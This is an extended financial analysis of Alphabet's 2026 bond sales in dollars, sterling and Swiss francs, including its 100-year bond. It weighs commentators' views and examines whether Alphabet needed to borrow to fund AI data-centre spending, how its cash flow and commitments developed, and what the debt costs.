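Petra Tschudin, a board member of the Swiss National Bank, also called Alphabet's franc sale the biggest ever on the Swiss market, in Bloomberg's *SNB Touts Record Number of New Bonds and Issuers on Swiss Market* (2026). But GlobalCapital's *Swiss rush to Roche* describes an earlier deal in which Roche borrowed CHF 4 billion for six months, so Alphabet's sale seems to be the record only if one excludes very short-term debt. GlobalCapital's *Switzerland could be the next feeding ground for hungry hypers* (2026) made the safer claim that the sale was the biggest by a foreign company.

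Alphabet's largest franc note was CHF 905 million, below the CHF 1 billion at which Swiss bankers call a single foreign bond a "Matterhorn". But the five notes together were very large for the market. The next day, the Swiss government sold CHF 372 million of bonds at auction, about an eighth of what Alphabet had just borrowed in francs.

### The Swiss market after the sale

The sale may have strengthened the franc. Howes quoted Société Générale analysts who thought it was the most likely reason the franc rose that day, when investors were buying riskier assets, which normally weakens the franc. The explanation is plausible because foreign investors need francs to buy franc bonds. But Swiss funds already have francs, and Alphabet would have pushed the franc down if it exchanged the proceeds for dollars.

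Alphabet's effect on the volume of franc bond sales is easier to see. Two weeks later, Christian Spahn, who runs franc bond sales at Deutsche Bank, said companies had sold CHF 5.5 billion of bonds so far in 2026, about 40% ahead of the 2025 pace. He thought sales could realistically exceed CHF 25 billion for the year, mostly from international companies, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Bond Market Eyes Blowout Sales Boosted by Alphabet's Debut* (2026).

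Alphabet accounted for more than half of that CHF 5.5 billion. Other companies had sold about CHF 2.4 billion by late February, almost 40% behind the 2025 pace, so the boom in Swiss company bonds was due entirely to Alphabet. Some companies may have delayed their own sales to avoid competing with it, in which case the underlying market was healthier than these figures suggest.

More borrowers did follow. Foreign companies had already been borrowing in Switzerland because interest rates were low, they could reach a wider range of lenders, and swapping francs into other currencies cost little. The laboratory equipment maker Danaher had raised CHF 1.25 billion in October 2025, and the French gas company Air Liquide was preparing its first franc bonds when Spahn spoke.

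In May, Amazon raised CHF 2.82 billion in six parts, just short of Alphabet's total. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026) reports that Amazon's banks increased the size of the sale several times, but the spreads ended near the middle of the ranges they had first suggested. Amazon seems to have used the strong demand to borrow more, and to have lowered its borrowing costs only slightly.

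That month was the busiest for new franc bonds since March 2009, Stefan Bosshard of the Swiss stock exchange said in an interview with SIX (2026), the company that runs the exchange. He said the American technology companies made the headline deals, but he also pointed to large sales by the governments of Slovakia and Poland.

By October, the Swiss news agency SDA was attributing the boom to US technology groups (Rychlewska, 2026, *Franken-Anleihenmarkt boomt dank US-Techkonzernen*), but they were only part of it. finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im Oktober* (2026) reported that 2026 had already become the market's biggest year ever, after a particularly busy month for Swiss borrowers. The previous year had also set a record, with almost CHF 100 billion of new bonds from all borrowers, so Alphabet's sale equaled only about 3% of a normal recent year's issuance.

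GlobalCapital asked in February whether Swiss investors would keep accepting very large sales or grow more cautious as supply increased. They kept buying for most of the year. But in November, wider spreads slowed new sales, and investors who had bought eagerly began to hold back, according to finews.ch's *Primärmarkt im November* (2026). By then, banks were preparing for January, usually a busy month for new franc bonds.

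## Three readings of the sale

Alphabet borrowed $31.5 billion in two days and turned away most of the money bidders offered. Investors and commentators agreed that lenders were eager but disagreed about why. Some credited Alphabet's finances, and others thought lenders had grown careless late in a boom. A third view was that the 100-year bond, at least, had more to do with insurers and pension funds than with AI.

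### A strong company borrowing early

Supporters of the sale first point to what Alphabet is buying. On the February results call, Ashkenazi said that data centres and networking equipment would again take about 40% of Alphabet's investment in 2026, and that the company might spread the cost of a building over 40 years or longer. If Alphabet paid for that building with three-year loans, it would have to find new lenders about a dozen times, at whatever interest rates they wanted, whereas with a 40-year loan it would know the cost from the start.

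By this measure, Alphabet borrowed cautiously. At the midpoint of its forecast, the 40% of capital expenditure that goes to longer-lived assets is about $72 billion for 2026 alone, while the February notes that run for 30 years or more total only about $8.8 billion. The other 60% goes to servers, which wear out much sooner. Notes due within ten years make up about 58% of the sale, so the debt's maturities roughly match the lives of the assets, though perhaps by coincidence.

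That argument doesn't apply to the 100-year bond, which will outlast the buildings. Supporters of the bond say few companies could sell one. Alphabet can "credibly issue at that tenor", or length, Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management said in Global Finance's *Alphabet Taps Debt Markets With 100-Year Issuance*. The company has fixed its interest cost on £1 billion for a century and won't have to refinance the debt during that time.

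Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, told Global Finance that Alphabet may also expect inflation to reduce the real value of what it has to repay. If prices rise by 2% a year, £1 billion in 2126 will buy what about £138 million buys today. But lenders know this, and part of their 6.142% yield compensates them for it. Alphabet therefore gains only if inflation turns out higher than lenders expected.

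Marcus Ashworth, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote a fuller defence of the whole sale on 10 February, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. He focused more on the range of bonds than on any single one. Alphabet now has bonds of many lengths trading in several currencies, so investors can see what the company pays to borrow for seven years in dollars or fifteen in sterling, and can more easily find a buyer when they want to sell. Ashworth expected this to make Alphabet's debt more attractive and its future borrowing cheaper. He also thought the bonds would appeal to investors who wanted an alternative to government debt.

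His last, weaker argument was that Alphabet's plans should return far more than its debt costs. That is mainly a reason to own the shares, since high returns help lenders only by making a default less likely.

Alphabet's executives said little about the bonds in February. Ashkenazi, the finance chief, told analysts before the sale that the company wanted to invest "in a fiscally responsible way". She was more specific in June, in a presentation that Alphabet (2026) published when it announced a sale of new shares, which it later expected to raise about $85 billion. She described access to lenders around the world as part of the company's long-term strategy, "particularly given the scale and capital intensity of the current opportunity". By then Alphabet owed just over $100 billion in six currencies, more than twice its long-term debt at the end of 2025.

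The June share sale can support either side. A supporter would say that Alphabet was wise to reach new lenders in February, before its spending grew further. A sceptic would reply that Alphabet probably needed the money all along, since it borrowed this much and then sold shares four months later.

### Lenders accepting too little late in a boom

Alex Ralph of Nedgroup objected to both the borrower and the timing of the 100-year bond. "I could not justify taking such a long maturity bond in most companies," he told Bloomberg, least of all in one whose industry keeps changing. He also said such bonds "tend to have a habit of calling the top of a market".

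Song Jin Lee, a credit strategist at HSBC, expanded on the first objection. Lee expected the AI industry to survive but called the "relative pecking order" of its companies "quite unpredictable" (Abdullahi, 2026, *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push*).

This uncertainty is worse for lenders than for shareholders. Someone who owns shares in five AI companies can absorb several failures if one of the others grows tenfold. A lender might instead hold equal amounts of five companies' bonds, each paying 1.2 percentage points more than government debt. If one company defaults and its lenders recover 40% of face value, the loss cancels ten years of that extra income from all five bonds.

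Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, compared Alphabet with Motorola. He wrote that 1997, when Motorola sold its 100-year bond, was "the last year Motorola was considered a big deal". Slashdot's *Google Lines Up 100-Year Sterling Bond Sale* (2026) reproduces his comments from Substack, and International Business Times UK's *Michael Burry Compares Alphabet's 100-Year Bonds to Motorola's Downfall After Similar Move* reports a similar post on X. At the start of 1997, Motorola was among the 25 largest American companies by both market value and revenue. Burry wrote that it now ranked 232nd by market value, with sales of only $11 billion.

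The comparison rests on one case. IBM sold a 100-year bond in 1996 and is still one of the world's larger technology companies. Motorola's decline also hurt its shareholders far more than its lenders, who still collect interest on the part of the bond that remains outstanding. Burry's example is good evidence that a leading technology company can lose its position within a few years, but much weaker evidence about whether such a company will stop paying its debts.

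GlobalCapital made the argument about timing at greatest length, in an editorial the week of the sale. Demand for bonds had pushed spreads to record lows, or to levels last seen before the 2008 crisis, and the editorial treated 100-year bonds as a sign of such strong demand. Austria sold one in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%. The day after Alphabet's sterling sale, investors were bidding 58.60 for the Austrian bond, so an original buyer who sold then would have lost about two-fifths of the price, before counting interest. The Dutch bank Rabobank had S&P's highest rating when it sold a 100-year dollar bond in 2010, but lost that rating in November 2011.

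These precedents are less alike than they seem. Austria's lenders lost money because interest rates rose from exceptionally low levels, and would have lost it even if Austria's credit had been perfect. Alphabet borrowed at a much higher rate, after interest rates had begun to fall from a recent peak, as GlobalCapital acknowledged. Rabobank sold its bond two years after the 2008 crisis, an unlikely time for a credit boom to peak. Still, the examples show that lenders can be very confident about a 100-year loan and regret it within a few years.

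Lenders could also lose money on Alphabet's bond without a default. If they began to demand a yield half a percentage point higher from the company, the price of the 100-year bond would fall by about 7.5%, which is more than a year's interest. GlobalCapital doubted that all the buyers expected Alphabet to exist in 2126. It thought they were counting on selling the bond to someone who did.

Analysts at Covenant Review, which studies bond contracts, complained instead that Alphabet's bonds had "no meaningful restrictive covenants", which are promises that limit what a borrower may do. They accepted that Alphabet might be a low-risk borrower but called the omission a "bad market precedent" because other large technology companies do make such promises, according to the Reuters report in RTÉ. If lenders were accepting both small spreads and weak contracts, that would fit Ralph's view of the market.

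### Buyers who needed long bonds

The 100-year bond can be explained with hardly any reference to AI. Life insurers, pension funds and endowments have to make payments decades from now, and companies sell few bonds that last as long, Nicholas Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors told Reuters. Nick Hayes, who manages bond funds at AXA IM, called sterling "the go-to asset class for long-dated credit" in City AM. The University of Oxford, the medical charity Wellcome Trust and the French energy company EDF, none of which was building data centres for AI, had all sold 100-year sterling bonds before Alphabet.

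Ashworth suspected that reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had asked for the bond in advance. He argued that very long bonds can reduce the capital these firms need to hold under the European Union's Solvency II rules. He added that an insurer can get the interest-rate sensitivity it wants in its portfolio by combining a little very long debt with easily traded ten-year bonds, instead of buying 20- to 50-year bonds, which can be hard to sell.

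Buying at a small spread isn't necessarily a mistake for a buyer like this. An insurer that needs long bonds to match its long-term obligations may accept a lower yield than a hedge fund would. It could think that AI companies are spending far too much and still buy Alphabet's bond, provided it trusts the advertising business to keep bringing in enough cash to cover the payments.

Pension funds fit this explanation less well than insurers. Rob Skelton of the pensions adviser First Actuarial told Pensions Expert that the bond "isn't a very good fit" for most British schemes that promise a set pension. Their youngest members are around 50 and nobody new is joining, so most will have no one left to pay in a hundred years. Local authority schemes are an exception because they still admit new members. Barry Jones of Isio found Alphabet's shorter bonds "more interesting", though he thought some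 schemes might like the 100-year bond's high coupon.

Ashworth himself gave a reason to doubt that there is much demand for 100-year bonds. He wrote that the British government doesn't issue them because pension funds and life insurers don't want such debt consistently enough to support regular trading. A £1 billion sale could still succeed, since a handful of large institutions could buy most of it. But his explanation suggests that a second or third company might find fewer buyers.

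The size of the bond leaves the question open. Bankers expected to sell about £750 million when orders stood at £5.75 billion, according to Abdullahi. Orders then rose to £9.5 billion, but Alphabet increased the sale by only £250 million. It may have wanted no more 100-year debt, or its banks may have judged that few bidders would hold the bond for long.

This explanation also covers only a small part of the sale, since the 100-year bond raised about 4% of the total. Insurers and pension funds probably bought many of the other long notes too, but they can't be the main reason for the strong demand for three-year dollar debt. No one outside the sale had a full list of buyers in February. Fortune (2026) noted a month later that more details would emerge only as investors published their holdings.

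### Where the views overlap

Most of these commentators held more than one view. Richard Carter, head of fixed income research at the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, told City AM that the bond "plays into" the story of very heavy AI borrowing, but that he saw "very little sign of any indigestion" in the market for investment-grade company debt. GlobalCapital's editorial spoke of portents but accepted that insurers need long bonds and that the sterling market has too few of them. Fortune's article complained that longer debt pays little extra, while noting that pension funds and life insurers are natural buyers of it.

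Some of the disagreement arises because a small spread is good for Alphabet and bad for its lenders. Ashworth can therefore be right that the company borrowed well even if Ralph is also right to stay away. Selling bonds in many markets can also be seen as a sign of strength or of strain. Ashworth thought it showed that Alphabet could borrow easily in every major market, but Andrea Seminara, chief executive of the hedge fund Redhedge, thought AI companies had to borrow more and so were "testing everything, all the available pockets and appetite".

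Ashworth expected more borrowing too. He thought AI investment would take at least half of Alphabet's yearly revenue, but his revenue figure, around $340 billion, was too low. A share of two-fifths is more likely, which is still a lot for a business that once needed little equipment relative to its income.

### What remains in dispute

The clearest disagreement is over whether Alphabet needed to borrow. Supporters think it could have paid for its plans without the February money and chose to borrow while terms were good. Seminara thought the large AI companies had to borrow. Alphabet's cash, income and rate of spending can help settle this, as can the share sale in June.

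People who called the money cheap also used different measures. Semafor pointed out that Alphabet's 100-year bond had a smaller spread over government debt than the average American 30-year mortgage. That comparison makes Alphabet's spread look better than it should, because American homeowners can usually repay early without a penalty when interest rates fall, and lenders charge them for that right. It would be fairer to compare Alphabet with similar companies, using the full interest rate each paid as well as the spread.

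Whether lenders got a good bargain depends partly on how risky the 100-year bond is compared with a shorter one. Piers Ronan, head of debt capital markets at Truist Securities, called buying it "a great idea" because its duration risk was "not much higher than the 30-year". Duration is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. But GlobalCapital warned that even a slight rise in interest rates could cause sharp losses.

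The coupon explains much of the difference between them. Ashworth calculated that Alphabet's bond pays back its price in under 17 years, whereas an Austrian bond due in 2120, with a coupon of 0.85%, will never pay as much in interest as its face value. At £6.125 a year, the interest on £100 of Alphabet's bond passes £100 with the seventeenth payment, without the compound interest that Ashworth credited. An investor who reinvested each payment at the original yield would earn £100 in about 12 years. The Austrian losses are therefore a poor guide to what Alphabet's lenders would lose if yields rose by the same amount.

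Covenant Review's complaint raises the harder question of which promises about debt or income would still be useful to lenders in 2080, after mergers, break-ups and changes in the business that nobody can foresee. Nuwan Goonetilleke, head of capital markets at the insurer Phoenix Group, said the bond's term went beyond "any realistic forecasting horizon". If he is right, the contract matters more than any forecast of Alphabet's profits, and buyers who accepted a weak contract gave up valuable protection.

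Goonetilleke nevertheless expected other large AI companies to follow Alphabet in selling sterling bonds. Their sales can help show whether the demand was lasting. If insurers and pension funds steadily need long company bonds, later borrowers with similar ratings should find buyers at similar spreads. If February's lenders were mostly drawn by the sale's popularity, Alphabet and its rivals should have had to pay more once the excitement faded.

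The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, might also have to pay more interest because they borrow so much. Morgan Stanley expected them to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025, and John Atkins of PitchBook told Axios that the figure could reach $500 billion. Some strategists thought this much borrowing could push up spreads across the corporate bond market without causing a credit crunch.

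Alphabet's strength may offer little protection against that, because a fund that limits its exposure to one borrower or industry has to stop buying at some point, however good the company is. In a single day, Alphabet went from having no sterling debt to being the fifth-largest investment-grade corporate borrower in the currency, according to Pensions Expert.

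## Whether Alphabet needed to borrow

Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, four times what it raised in February, so on that figure alone it did not need the bond sale. But in the first nine months of 2026 it raised about $147 billion by borrowing and selling new shares, and by autumn it was spending more on data centres and equipment than its business brought in.

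### Money without a label

Repaying older debt turned out to be a small part of the "general corporate purposes" named in the sale documents. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter shows $1.5 billion of debt repaid and $31.4 billion of new debt, almost exactly the amount raised in the February sale.

The unusual expense that quarter was acquisitions, which cost $33.6 billion, most of it for the security company Wiz. The business brought in $45.8 billion, which covered the $35.7 billion spent on data centres and equipment and left $10.1 billion. Alphabet's cash and securities ended the quarter within $3 million of where they started.

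The bond proceeds and advertising revenue were mixed together, so either could be said to have paid for Wiz or for the data centres. Without the bonds, Alphabet would still have had to pay for Wiz, which it had agreed to buy in March 2025. If it had also kept building at the same pace, it would still have had about $95 billion at the end of March 2026.

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet raised $56.2 billion of debt and spent $55.7 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter. Cash from operations exceeded capital expenditure by $4.3 billion over those six months.

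The accounts for the months after the sale therefore don't confirm that Alphabet was borrowing "to fund AI", but the case is much stronger for the year as a whole. In its annual report, filed four days before the dollar sale, Alphabet wrote that it had raised debt and might seek more, or other kinds of financing, to support its capital spending. It would have had little reason to write that if it expected to pay for its data centres out of its own income.

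Alphabet's June *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for a sale of new shares lists "capital expenditures for AI infrastructure and global compute" among the uses of the money. The bond documents include no such statement, but Alphabet probably had the same expense in mind when it sold the bonds.

### The accounts from 2024 to September 2026

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Figures up to June 2026 come from Alphabet's annual and quarterly reports, and most of the third-quarter figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

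| | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 125.3 | 164.7 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 52.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 72.8 | 73.3 | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Share buybacks | 62.2 | 45.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dividends | 7.4 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | about 2.9 |
| Cash and securities at end | 95.7 | 126.8 | 126.8 | 242.5 | – |
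| Long-term debt at end | 10.9 | 46.5 | 77.5 | 98.2 | about 125 |

The third-quarter dividend and the September debt figure are both estimates. The dividend is calculated from the rates Alphabet declared and its number of shares. The debt figure is calculated from long-term debt of $21.6 billion in September 2025, which grew by about 479% over the following year, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site.

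In 2024 Alphabet gave its shareholders nearly all of its free cash flow. In 2025 capital expenditure and cash from operations each rose by $39 billion, so free cash flow barely changed. Some of the extra cash came from a US tax change that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner, which meant that the spending itself held down Alphabet's tax bill.

Alphabet didn't need to borrow in 2025. It raised $37.3 billion from lenders and paid out $55 billion to shareholders. It could have avoided the debt by buying back fewer shares.

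Alphabet's share buybacks fell from $15.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $5.5 billion in the last, and then stopped, although the board had authorised another $69.5 billion. Companies with money to spare don't usually cut buybacks like this. The slowdown began before the February 2026 bond sale, which suggests that Alphabet's managers already expected to need the cash.

### What Alphabet could have paid for itself

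A rough estimate in February would have shown Alphabet's expected payments in 2026 exceeding its cash from operations by about $40 billion. If cash from operations grew by 15%, as revenue had in 2025, it would reach about $189 billion. Capital expenditure at the midpoint of the February forecast would use $180 billion of that, leaving $9 billion. The agreed purchases of Wiz and Intersect (a developer of data centres and power supplies) would take about $37 billion, dividends $10 billion, and notes falling due $2 billion.

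Alphabet would then have finished 2026 with about $87 billion, without selling any bonds or shares. The tax it pays when employees receive shares would have lowered that figure, but not by enough to make borrowing necessary. The company also had $10 billion of unused credit lines, and its board had authorized it to borrow up to $25 billion for short periods by selling commercial paper.

That sum only runs to December, though, and Alphabet planned to keep building after that. It expected to spend more each year, so it couldn't comfortably run down its savings in the first. It had also signed $149.1 billion of purchase commitments by the end of 2025, of which $113 billion fell due within a year. Many of these were for equipment already included in the $180 billion, so they shouldn't be counted twice, but they limited how far Alphabet could cut spending if the year went badly.

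Borrowing early was also a cheap precaution. The seventeen February notes cost Alphabet about $1.4 billion a year in interest, or 4.4% of what it borrowed. In the first quarter alone, it earned $1.4 billion of interest on its own cash and securities, an annual rate that was also about 4.4%. As long as Alphabet kept the borrowed money in the bank, the interest it earned on that money would roughly cover the interest it owed. That could change, because interest on cash moves with market rates and most of the notes' coupons are fixed for a decade or more.

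Based on the information available in February, Alphabet could have paid its bills for the year without borrowing and still kept a large reserve.

### The turn to negative cash flow

Free cash flow fell below zero in the second quarter, when Alphabet generated $39.1 billion in cash from its operations and spent $44.9 billion on property and equipment. Revenue of $119.8 billion still beat analysts' forecasts by 2.2%, according to the S&P Global note *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026), but the shares dipped as Alphabet raised its forecast for capital expenditure.

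Alphabet reported a net profit of $112.2 billion in the same quarter, largely because it recorded $99 billion of unrealized gains on shares it owned, mostly in SpaceX and a private company. Those gains brought in no money, so Alphabet could still be short of cash despite the profit.

The deficit widened to $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Analysts had expected only $2.7 billion, ifeng.com reported. Operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, but cash from operations fell 13%.

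Rijo traces most of that difference to working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold stock and customers' unpaid bills. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, whereas a year earlier it had released $3.8 billion. Without any change in working capital, Alphabet would have had positive free cash flow of about $8 billion.

Alphabet should recover some of the money it has put into inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. The company now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. If the inventory is mostly TPU systems awaiting delivery, Alphabet will get the cash back when customers pay. But its results don't include an explanation for the increase, and if hardware sales grow every quarter, Alphabet will keep needing more stock.

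The second-quarter deficit also looks smaller than it was because free cash flow counts capital expenditure only when Alphabet pays for it. By the end of June, Alphabet had received $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it hadn't yet paid for, $5 billion more than three months earlier. If it had paid for equipment on arrival, the deficit would have been about $11 billion instead of $5.9 billion.

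Alphabet can afford a deficit this size. In the second quarter its operating income was 32 times its interest expense, and it still earned more interest than it paid. Rijo calculates that its free cash flow over the twelve months to September was $19.7 billion, though that was down 73% from a year before.

The forecasts matter more than either quarter's results. In October Alphabet expected capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, up from the $175 billion to $185 billion it had announced in February. That implies spending of $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year. If cash from operations matched the record $52.4 billion of the same quarter in 2025, it would fall short of that spending by $11 billion to $21 billion.

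Alphabet expected to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Its operations generated about $180 billion in cash in the twelve months to September 2026, which would have to grow by two-thirds to cover that spending. The shortfall would be about $94 billion if operating cash grew by 15%, and about $67 billion if it grew by 30%. Alphabet would have to cover the shortfall with money from its savings, lenders or shareholders.

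### The June share sale

Alphabet turned to its shareholders first, at the beginning of June. It received much less that month than the almost $85 billion the press usually reports for the share sale.

Alphabet raised $20.5 billion after costs by selling ordinary shares to the public, and another $10 billion by selling shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built. It raised a further $19 billion from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a 6.25% dividend for about three years and then turns into ordinary shares. Together, these sales raised about $49.6 billion that month.

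The rest of the headline figure was a programme that lets Alphabet gradually sell up to $40 billion of shares on the market. Alphabet said it would use this money mainly for the tax due when employees receive shares. Until then, it had held back some of each employee's shares and paid the tax in cash. Payments related to employees' shares came to $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Selling new shares instead lets Alphabet keep the cash, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company.

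Alphabet sold none of these shares in June. In the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of stock, presumably through the programme, and $28.7 billion of new notes. Together these raised more than four times the quarter's cash deficit.

Alphabet would have had no reason to sell shares if it had only wanted to take advantage of low spreads. Selling shares reduces existing owners' portion of all future profits, and until the previous winter Alphabet had been buying its own shares back. It most likely expected to need more money than it wanted to borrow. Raising some of the money from shareholders also limits the growth of debt, which helps protect a high credit rating.

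Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst, wrote in October that Alphabet was now paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, quotes him describing this as a "how do we pay for it" problem, not a "nobody wants it" problem. His claim about shareholders' money is slightly overstated, because cash from operations still covered 82% of capital expenditure that quarter.

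### How much of the cash pile was borrowed

The share sale also complicates what looks like the best evidence that Alphabet didn't need outside money: its cash and securities almost doubled in the second quarter, to $242.5 billion, far more than it owed.

The cash flow statement accounts for only about $34 billion of that increase. The other $81 billion must have come from changes in the value or classification of securities Alphabet already owned, and its stake in SpaceX is the obvious candidate. Alphabet's total for cash and securities includes publicly traded shares but not stakes in private companies, so a stake enters the total when a private company goes public.

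Without that $81 billion, Alphabet had about $161 billion. The SpaceX stake is still valuable, but its price can fall, and selling a large part quickly would probably push the price down. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter.

If Alphabet had raised no debt and sold no shares in 2026 but had otherwise spent the same, its reserves, apart from that $81 billion, would have fallen to about $55 billion by the end of June. The third-quarter deficit and dividends would have taken them below $45 billion, with the most expensive quarter of the year still to come. The likely shortfall in 2027 would then have used up the rest.

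If Alphabet had skipped only the February sale, it would still have had about $130 billion at the end of June. It could have skipped any one round of fundraising, but skipping all of them would have required it to spend less.

Alphabet might have postponed some of its spending instead of borrowing. For example, the $22 billion it put into private companies in the first half was easier to postpone than a half-built data centre. In this sense, Alphabet needed outside money because of its own ambitions, and could have kept paying for everything itself if it had been content with its existing business.

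### Contracts for later years

Alphabet's spending plans are becoming harder to reverse, because it has signed contracts for much of what it intends to buy. The September figures come from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on Alphabet's third-quarter filing.

| Billions of dollars | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 149.1 | 811.0 | 924.4 |
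| Leases that have not yet begun | 58.5 | 85.2 | 130.5 |

The purchase commitments include chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and some run past 2031. They overlap with future capital expenditure, so adding the two would count some spending twice. But they are more than six times what they were when investors bought the February bonds. About $201 billion of the June total was due within a year, more than Alphabet's business brought in over the twelve months to September.

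Most of the leases are for data centres that other companies own or are building, and they can run for up to 26 years. A lease counts as a liability on the balance sheet only once it begins, so Alphabet's $125 billion of long-term debt in September did not include another $130 billion of promised rent. Alphabet still has to pay that rent, though spreading it over two decades makes it a lighter burden than the same amount of debt due soon.

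Alphabet has also promised to cover the payments on certain data centres if their tenants stop paying, though it may then use the buildings itself or rent them to someone else. The most it could owe under these promises, called backstops, was $22.6 billion at the end of 2025. By June it was $51.4 billion, and Alphabet had agreed in outline to another $24.1 billion. Rijo puts backstops and guarantees at $98.5 billion in September.

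Alphabet will probably never pay most of that. But many tenants could fail together if demand for AI computing fell sharply, and Alphabet would then have spare capacity in its own data centres and little use for theirs.

These contracts help to explain why the two sides disagreed in February about whether Alphabet had to borrow. Alphabet could have managed without the bonds, as the supporters thought. Andrea Seminara's view that AI companies had to borrow was premature for Alphabet then, but it describes the company's position by the summer fairly well, if selling shares counts as an alternative to borrowing.

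Alphabet's managers probably expected to need more money. They had stopped buying back shares and had warned in the annual report that they might seek more financing. Within five months of the sale, they signed more than $600 billion of additional commitments, and large supply agreements usually take time to negotiate. The February bonds were most likely an early part of a much larger plan, sold before Alphabet needed the money. No public document shows how large a plan the managers had in mind at the time.

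### Whether the spending earns enough

Needing outside money is no sign of trouble if the investments earn more than the interest on the debt. A profitable business that can earn 20% on new equipment should borrow at 5% to buy more of it. The case for Alphabet's borrowing therefore depends on how much its data centres will earn. Its third-quarter results, published on 28 October, gave investors reasons for both optimism and worry.

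Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Ashkenazi had said on Alphabet's February results call that just over half of the company's machine-learning computing power would go to the cloud business in 2026. Cloud, which received the largest share of the new equipment, was Alphabet's fastest-growing division.

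Customers had also promised to spend much more, and Alphabet's revenue backlog reached $567.7 billion in September. In March, when the company last gave a breakdown, nearly all of the backlog came from Google Cloud, and Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years.

The backlog is smaller than the $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, though, and some of it comes from customers with ties to Google. According to Rijo, Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google is a minority shareholder, accounts for $16.8 billion of the backlog. That is only 3% of the total, but its orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from unrelated customers.

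Google Cloud's profits may also overstate what AI earns. The business earned $8.8 billion in the second quarter, but Alphabet reports most of the cost of its shared AI research separately, under central costs. Those central costs, which are mainly for that research, came to $5.8 billion that quarter. Some of the research cost belongs to Google Cloud, but not all of it, because the research also serves Search and other products.

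Elsewhere the results were disappointing. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first. Rijo reports that clicks on Google's ads rose 8%, compared with 11% for the first nine months. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, which cut the company's value by more than $280 billion.

David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought Google Cloud had performed well and that "the problem is everything else", including the fear that AI was taking business from Search. Gerut reported that Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives considered the cloud figures more important than Search's weaker quarter. Wagner's worry matters more to someone who lent to Alphabet in February. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, still earned $39.2 billion of operating income in the quarter, three and a half times as much as Google Cloud. That income makes the debt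 safe even if the data centres earn less than Alphabet hopes.

A rough calculation shows how much the investments need to earn. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, with 60% going to servers that last six years and the rest to buildings and other equipment that last 20 years on average, the assets would lose about $24 billion of value a year. A 6% return on the money, roughly what the 100-year bond pays its buyers, would add $12 billion in the first year. The 2026 investments would therefore have to bring in about $36 billion a year after running costs such as electricity. The $300 billion planned for 2027 would have to bring in another $54 billion.

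Google Cloud's annualized operating income in the third quarter was about $30 billion higher than a year earlier, even after depreciation on equipment already in use. If growth continues at this pace, the 2026 spending could pay for itself quite easily. But some of the increase came from selling TPU systems to customers, which brings in money once, whereas a server that Alphabet rents out can earn money for years.

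The answer also depends on how long the servers last. If better chips make them obsolete after four years instead of six, the income required from the 2026 spending rises from $36 billion to $46 billion a year.

Alphabet has yet to deduct most of this cost from its profits. It recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on property and equipment. Depreciation will keep rising for several years even if Alphabet stops increasing its spending. If Google Cloud can hold its operating margin near the 36% reported in October as depreciation rises, that would be good evidence that the investments are paying off. Positive free cash flow would be stronger evidence, as long as it came from higher income and not from Alphabet giving up on new data centres.

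## Whether the money was cheap

Alphabet can easily afford the interest on the February notes, about $1.4 billion a year, but that doesn't mean the money was cheap. Alphabet paid only slightly more than the US government to borrow dollars, but the government was paying far more than in 2020. The franc notes have the lowest coupons in the sale, but those coupons are a poor guide to what that money will cost.

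### The yearly interest bill

The dollar amounts below use February's exchange rates.

| Notes | Face value | Interest per year | Interest in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20 billion | $961 million | $961 million |
| Sterling | £5.5 billion | £292.2 million | about $398 million |
| Swiss franc | CHF 3.055 billion | CHF 32.3 million | about $42 million |
| Total | about $31.5 billion | | about $1.4 billion |

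The total was 0.35% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, or about 30 hours of sales, and 0.85% of its cash from operations, or about three days' worth. Rijo reports that cash from operations rose 13% to $127.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Nine months of interest on the February notes comes to about 0.8% of that, so the burden had hardly changed by autumn.

Alphabet's other notes cost more in total. The coupons on all the notes it had outstanding at the end of June total about $3.9 billion a year, and the $28.7 billion of notes it sold in the third quarter probably added more than $1 billion.

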